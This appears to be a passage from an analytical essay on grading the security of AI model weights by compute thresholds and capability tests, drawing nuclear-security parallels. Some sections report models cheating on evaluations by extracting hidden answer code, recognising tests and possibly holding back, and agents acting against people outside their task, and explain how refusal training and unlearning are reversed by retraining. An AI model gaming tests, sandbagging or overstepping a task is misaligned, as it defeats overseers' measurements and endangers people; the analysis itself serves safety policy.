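| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ | Companies had to notify the government, share the results of adversarial tests and report how they protected the weights | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ or more, unpublished weights only | A licence to export the weights | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |

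A model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the European Union's threshold but below California's. The law firm Fenwick's analysis, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by other technical evidence, including benchmarks, so a developer can't avoid classification simply by staying under 10²⁵.

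Most of these duties concern information and testing. The Diffusion Rule went further, because it used the number of operations used to train a model to decide where a company could store the model's weights and how securely it had to protect them.

### An export control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The framework added the weights of advanced AI models to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence, under classification number 4E091, and widened controls on AI chips.

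The entry covered closed weights, which the developer has not published, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and curating the data did not. The bureau called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

It also gave two reasons for the figure. The first was that controlling weights below 10²⁶ would achieve little, because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. That reason concerns whether a control could work, not how much harm a theft would do. The second was a forecast by government experts that the next generation of models, at 10²⁶, would make dangerous activities considerably easier.

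The rule applied worldwide, even to models trained abroad if the developer had used certain chips or equipment subject to US export controls. The bureau would normally approve licences for 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a listed place could store weights without a licence in most countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. To use that exception, they had to ensure that whoever held the weights followed specified security measures. The rule did not affect customers who only used a model through its developer's servers.

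In nuclear terms, the amount of training compute determined whether weights fell into the protected category at all, and their destination then determined the conditions. The bureau defended its strictness by arguing that one diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do, and that nobody could reliably stop further copying.

#### A floor set by free models

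The rule did not control closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because a thief would have no reason to steal a model when anyone could download a better one. The bureau expressed this limit as the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If that number were 3 × 10²⁶, closed models trained on fewer operations would be exempt, even those trained on more than 10²⁶. Developers could classify their own models or ask the bureau for a ruling.

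This made the threshold partly a measure of capability, but left unclear whose training methods to assume. The bureau noted that developers of closed models had proprietary techniques that got more capability from the same computation. A company with unusually good methods might train a model that beat the best free one while using fewer operations than a typical developer would need to match the free model.

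A second exclusion covered people who fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the result private. They could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the additional training, or 25 percent of the number in the first exclusion, whichever was higher. With that number at 3 × 10²⁶, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

#### Withdrawal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, under the new administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

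For the next year and a half the control went unenforced, but it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the middle of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A legal decision from the US Government Accountability Office, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

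The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, when it issued a new rule on remote access to AI chips (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new rule still counts computing power, but as the capacity of chips in data centres. A supplier needs a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

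Because nobody ever enforced the control on weights, there is no record of how well the compute threshold worked. The department's stated objections were about American leadership in AI, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether 10²⁶ was a good measure.

### How fast the line drifts

Nuclear thresholds can stay fixed, but the same amount of training compute yields more capability every year because developers remove duplicated text from their data, improve the design of their models and find better ways to train them. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, a model that once took C operations takes C/rᵗ after t years. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the requirement falls as follows.

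| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the slower rate, the training compute needed for a capability falls from the American threshold to the European one, which is ten times lower, in about 25 months. At the faster rate, it takes 15 months.

The compute needed for a given level of performance falls at an uncertain rate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that it halves about every eight months, a little under a threefold drop each year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. After two years, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations could therefore need between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵, a more than eightfold range. Ho and colleagues measured performance by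 how well models predict ordinary text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, might fall faster or slower.

Specialists sometimes correct for the drift with "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the training methods. That would do for compute roughly what enrichment does for uranium. But a machine can measure enrichment directly, while the efficiency of a training method has to be inferred from how well the resulting models perform. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than a raw count of operations, but much harder to measure.

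They also argue that the drift is gradual. A regulator that reviewed the threshold every year could keep up with a threefold yearly change if it knew the rate. It would have to lower the threshold to keep catching the same capability, while the growing number of large models would create pressure to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models past 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 past 10²⁶. In its projections, both counts grow by more each year.

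### When less compute makes a stronger model

Correcting for drift would not be enough, because more compute does not always mean more capability, even among models of the same year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI had shifted its effort from pre-training to later stages of training. A scale based on compute would have given GPT-5 a lower grade than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

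Later training can have effects out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and uses 1 percent more on such improvements. The official total rises to 2.02 × 10²⁵, but the model may perform like one trained with between 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶.

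#### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model can keep much of the larger one's ability, so the compute used in its own training is a poor guide to what it can do. Fenwick describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" and then a "student" that is nearly as good but took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

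This matters more for theft than for most regulation. A company might keep the teacher's weights in its most secure facility and copy the student's to data centres around the world, because the student costs less to run. If training compute set the grade, the student's weights would get weaker protection despite being more exposed.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines this kind of problem in legal terms. A developer could fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, or expand a trained model instead of starting from scratch. In each case, a narrow count of training compute would miss part of the earlier computation.

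A rule for adding up training compute would therefore have to cover everything that went into one model, including the training of any models it was derived from. A thief could combine neighbouring stocks of plutonium in one bomb, but stealing two separate models trained on 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would not give them a model trained on 1.2 × 10²⁶, so a sum across a company's models would be meaningless. The EU's cumulative count is a step towards such a rule. But it is hard to say how much of a teacher model's training should count towards its student, and no constant like the American factor of 2.5 is available.

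#### Computation at the time of use

Someone who has the weights can also make a model perform better by letting it compute for longer, either to write out long chains of reasoning or to produce many answers and pick the best. This does not change the weights or add to the training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that a model below a compute threshold could match models above it this way.

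He also says that performance plateaus with any given technique, and that getting past the plateau takes considerable research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it.

Regulators could try to add computation at the time of use to the threshold, but Ord notes that the result would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. With stolen weights, the user is the thief, and a criminal with a few rented chips would get different abilities from the same file than a state with a large data centre. The grade would therefore depend on who the attacker is, as it does with DOE's discount for radiation. A cautious developer could assume the best-equipped thief, but would then need to test the model with a lot of computation.

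*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to the compute used to run a model.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these problems by using the compute threshold only as a first filter, which picks out models for notification and testing. The test results would then help decide which safeguards a model needs. If a high-compute model turned out to be harmless, the burden on its developer would be some paperwork and evaluations. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a way to pre-screen models during training, but denies that compute can govern what happens afterwards.

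*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports this with an argument about the consequences of mistakes. If a threshold only makes developers register a model, setting it too low leads at worst to some unnecessary forms. Rules that restrict what a developer may do with a model need a more careful weighing of costs and benefits. Strong protection for weights belongs with the restrictions, since it is expensive and slows down the researchers who work with the model every day. The argument therefore supports using compute to decide which weights to test, but gives much less support to using it to decide which weights need strong protection.

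Heim and Koessler make one exception for precautionary measures, which they would allow to be based on compute as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. This approach makes sense for weights because a company can relax its security after testing a model but can't recover a file stolen during the tests. Compute could therefore set a provisional grade at the start of a large training run, and a grade based on evidence about the model's abilities could replace it later.

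Models that a compute filter misses may go untested, which is a reason to set the threshold low and add other triggers, such as distillation from a model above the threshold. Under the forecast for 2028, a filter at 10²⁵ operations would send 84 more models to testing than one at 10²⁶. Neither would catch a model that matched an early-2025 run of 10²⁶ operations, because by the end of 2028 that would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and less than 10²³ if it falls sixfold. How much this matters for theft depends on whether anyone could by then download an equally capable model for free.

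## Could capability evaluations play the part of the category?

A compute threshold can identify the models that need testing, but someone then has to turn the test results into a grade. Network attacks are a convenient example of how that works.

A developer starts by describing the harmful ability. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links what its models can do to the safeguards they need. The framework's highest cyber threshold is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

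Nobody can test this on real power companies, so testers choose a measurable stand-in, such as a practice network. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by giving it suitable tools and plenty of computation and switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse.

Next, the developer compares the result with a threshold. For example, it might place a model in the top grade if the model takes over the practice network in at least half of its attempts. Finally, the developer adds a margin for error, perhaps by acting at 30 percent instead of 50, because the tests may have missed something and the model may improve before the next round. Another competent tester might reasonably choose differently at every step.

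### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured uplift directly in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

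The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

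The trial does not rule out uplift from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

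After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the study in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a company had set its threshold at a doubling of the novice's chances, this result would not settle whether the models had reached it, though it would be fairly good evidence that they were below a threshold set at a tripling.

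*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect when it tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The laboratory trial is a closer proxy for the real crime, since someone at a screen doesn't have to keep cells alive. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial's result as a worst case, because more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models. Two in five of the participants with models in the trial never uploaded a picture to one.

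The control group is also wrong for grading protection against theft. The trial compared people who had models with people who had none, but a thief who fails to steal a model can still download an open-weight one. A trial designed for this purpose would give one group the closed model and the other the best open-weight model.

### When the score depends on the marking

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a piece of work a model can do on its own. It times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

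p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed at 2.5-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it counted cheating. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours.

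The 95 percent interval was 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations.

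A rule requiring everyone to mark cheating as failure would not suit every grade. It would suit a research grade, because someone who wants a month of research done gains little from a model that finds the answer key. But for a cyber grade, extracting hidden code demonstrates, on a small scale, the ability being graded. Cheating is also common in cyber tests. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of British government tests broke the rules, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs.

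METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well have been right, but another tester could not reproduce it from the time-horizon result.

The error is large by nuclear standards even when there is no dispute about cheating. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. DOE limits the error for its most sensitive inventories to 2 percent.

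The units are uneven too, so a threshold stated in hours is less precise than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

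METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

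Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. If he is right, grades based on benchmarks will tend to be too high, which would waste money on security but would not leave dangerous weights exposed.

### Practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on practice networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results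 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder range.

The last column of this table is a standard statistical calculation from the number of attempts, not a figure from AISI.

| Reported | Range | Model | Full successes | True success rates that fit the result |
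|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72 to 100 percent |
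| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 percent |

If the top grade started at a 50 percent success rate, testers could not tell from three successes in ten whether a model belonged in it. This error is the easiest to fix, because testers can run the model more often. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost under $20,000.

It is harder to know how closely a range resembles a real target. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

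Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons why the range was easier than a real network. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

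Other limitations may have made the test understate the models' ability. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, more computation or human guidance might improve the result. The test was therefore too easy in some ways and too restrictive in others, and nobody has measured either effect.

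GPT-6 Astra is at the top of the scale on AISI's hardest test but far from the top on another tester's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite.

### What a failed test leaves open

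If a model breaks into a practice network, testers know it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or they may not have found the right way to draw it out.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on ordinary computer networks before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking that equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in three of ten attempts, so a grade based on the April failure would have been out of date within about a month.

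The amount of computation a model is allowed also affects the result. For its estimates of trends over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It says the limit understates what the models can do. On The Last Ones it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, which a thief with enough chips could exceed.

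Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A model that held back during a test would get too low a grade, a problem that does not arise when weighing plutonium.

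Testers can reduce these problems. They can train the model further on the kind of task they want to measure, have experts work with it, and examine its written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and access to its unedited reasoning. These steps don't prove that a thief couldn't find a better method.

### Grading on "cannot rule out"

Because a model's failure on a test proves little, some developers now give the model the higher grade unless they can show that a lower one is enough. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

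Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not concluded that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

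OpenAI extended the same approach to cyber attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Two months earlier, it had warned that upcoming models might reach the High tier for cyber capability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27 to 76 percent between August and November 2025.

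Later evidence doesn't necessarily resolve the doubt. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose results came out nine months after the model's release. The trial's estimate was too uncertain to confirm or refute Anthropic's decision.

The precautionary rule makes sense for weights, since nobody can undo a theft, but it puts more models in the top grade as the tests become less precise. Suppose a higher grade started at a time horizon of 30 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would put the model below that threshold, but the interval reaches 40 hours, so a cautious developer would choose the higher grade. If new models routinely exceed what the tests can measure, nearly all of them will get the top grade, and the grade will no longer separate one model from another.

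Companies can also respond differently to similar results. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the argument that they performed equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI nevertheless offered GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group. These decisions were about access rather than the protection of weights, but they show that a test score alone doesn't determine what a company does.

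Thresholds written in words also leave room for disagreement, because two people can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether they meet the threshold. After METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Her remark, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

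### One file, several grades

The same weights can have different grades in different fields. For example, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cyber attacks, and METR separately judged it below Critical for AI self-improvement. A company that runs a model on its own servers can treat the fields differently, by blocking dangerous biology questions while allowing ordinary programming. But a thief takes the whole file, so the weights need the protection required for their highest grade.

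A British nuclear site likewise takes the highest category of any material it holds. The American method of adding fractions would make less sense for models, because a model halfway to a biology threshold and halfway to a cyber threshold would not necessarily be able to do anything catastrophic. AI research may be an exception, because a model that is good at it could help a thief improve the model's other abilities, though nobody has a conversion factor for this.

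Taking the highest grade also works for a company that stores several models together, provided that stealing all of them gives a thief no important ability that the most capable one lacks. Evaluations therefore give a simpler rule for combining holdings than training compute does. The drawback is that each added field makes a false alarm more likely. If the evaluation in each of three fields has a 10 percent chance of wrongly putting a model in the top grade, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With six fields it is 47 percent.

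#### A single index

Another option is to combine many benchmarks into one number, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three together from published results, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, a model with an index of 150 would be expected to score 50 percent, and a model with an index of 160 would be expected to score 73 percent.

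An index is useful for following progress because Epoch can add harder benchmarks when models master the old ones. It also reflects improvements that don't show up in measures of training compute. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

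However, a general index is seriously flawed as a grade for weights because it averages scores across fields. A small model trained mainly on virology might score poorly overall because it is useless at mathematics and programming, yet give a thief more help with a dangerous virus than a far more capable general model would. Using the model's highest grade in any field would avoid this problem. An index is more suitable for choosing which general-purpose models to test, or for questioning a surprising result. METR used general benchmark scores in this way when its time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol did not work.

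### The general-purpose objection

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz (not the Horowitz who wrote the Sandia paper) reject nuclear technology as a model for AI governance in their 2025 article for the website AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI might make weapons easier to build, but so might training more physicists, and governments don't regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons.

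They also point out that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, a scarce material that a group of states can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them across borders, competitors will learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

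These are strong arguments against trying to stop the spread of AI with an export cartel like the one for nuclear materials. They have less force against graded security, which is about how well a company should guard a file it already has and doesn't want to share. A company can deny others access to its unpublished weights even if nobody can deny them access to AI in general. A stolen file, unlike a physicist, can also be copied in an afternoon and used in many places at once.

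It is no obstacle either that the value of model weights varies gradually, because regulators already draw workable lines on a gradual scale when they grade uranium by enrichment. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also argues that nuclear concepts can be useful for AI safety, although it mainly covers rivalry and norms between states.

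Two parts of the objection still hold. First, a model's grade should fall as open-weight models catch up, because stealing it then adds less to the danger. Second, a model's generality makes excessive protection more harmful. A vault of plutonium can stay shut for months, but a company needs to run its weights on many machines all day to serve its customers. A grading rule borrowed from nuclear security therefore has to count that harm more heavily than nuclear regulators do.

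### The weights exist before the grade

Capability thresholds have one clear advantage over compute thresholds, which is that a test of a dangerous ability is much closer to the consequence of theft than a count of operations is. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the danger is the same whether its developer used 10²⁶ operations or a tenth of that, so better training methods don't make the threshold obsolete. The tests still go out of date, as AISI found with Zero Energy, and a threshold based on uplift also moves when the free alternatives improve.

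The worst problem is timing. A nuclear operator knows the category of its material in advance, but a developer can't fully test a model until training is finished, and by then the weights already exist and can be stolen. Developers also save checkpoints during training, and the later ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

Thorough tests take time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Testing can also stop unexpectedly. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident, reported in August 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people outside their assigned task. It could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

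A developer also cannot wait until release to assign the grade. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and was using unreleased models to speed up its own research. A thief would have had good reason to want those weights even though no customer had used them.

A developer can allow for some of the delay in its margin. If an ability doubles every T months and the next test or security upgrade is n months away, the developer should act when the measured level reaches the threshold divided by 2^(n/T). In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer with a threshold of 40 hours and tests every six months should act at about 16.5 hours. If the stronger security takes a year to build, the developer should start building it at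 about 7 hours. Even starting then might be too late, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later substantially exceeded AISI's trend.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a provisional grade in August 2026, when it said during testing that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. It later decided that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards "during development and before release", as quoted by OODA Loop. Developers can't get even preliminary results until they have a model to test, so early training still needs a provisional grade based on the planned compute or the previous model's results. A developer needs much stronger evidence to lower that grade than to raise it.

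## What could lower a model's grade?

Regulators can lower the grade of nuclear material that a thief would have to purify, or that is too radioactive to carry away. A developer that has given a new model a high provisional grade would also like to lower it. It might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that it never learned dangerous information, that stolen weights wouldn't run on anyone else's hardware, or that thieves could download an equally capable model for free.

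### Refusal training

After pre-training, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned in the weights. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply.

OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to answer unsafe requests before publishing the original version in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding the model for such answers cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, which also improved its biology skills and its use of a web browser, the model beat the human experts' baseline. Grading the weights on the released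 version's score would have put them in the lowest category.

A thief can also run the model without the separate programs that companies use to screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A thief who lacked the skill to retrain a model could therefore wait for someone else to retrain a leaked copy.

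Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of further training. One of the better techniques, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a thief wouldn't need dangerous data to undo it.

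Refusal training and unlearning shouldn't lower the grade of the weights, because a thief could quickly undo them. Similarly, under the NRC staff's dilution rule, a steel container did not lower the grade of the material inside, because a thief could quickly open it. Both training methods are still useful against customers who reach the model through the company's servers.

### Leaving the knowledge out

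Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous material that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords connected with biological threats.

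The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set and 9 percent of the set for a final phase of training. A milder filter treated the main set the same way, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a second model and kept those the second model rated harmless. That removed about 5 percent of the final set. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

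The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

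The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this attack, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

That is a large improvement on a very weak defence. The attack used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. When uranium is enriched to just under 20 percent, nine-tenths of the enrichment work is already done, but a thief with a filtered model would have more than 99.9 percent of the computation already done. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the filter at less than $100 of computing time for someone who already has suitable data.

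O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap, but expect the data to be the bottleneck. The test they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly hazardous material might be much harder to put together. The deleted documents are therefore sensitive in their own right, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish theirs. A company that keeps everything its filter rejected has assembled the data a thief needs to undo the filter's effect, and should guard that collection as strictly as the weights.

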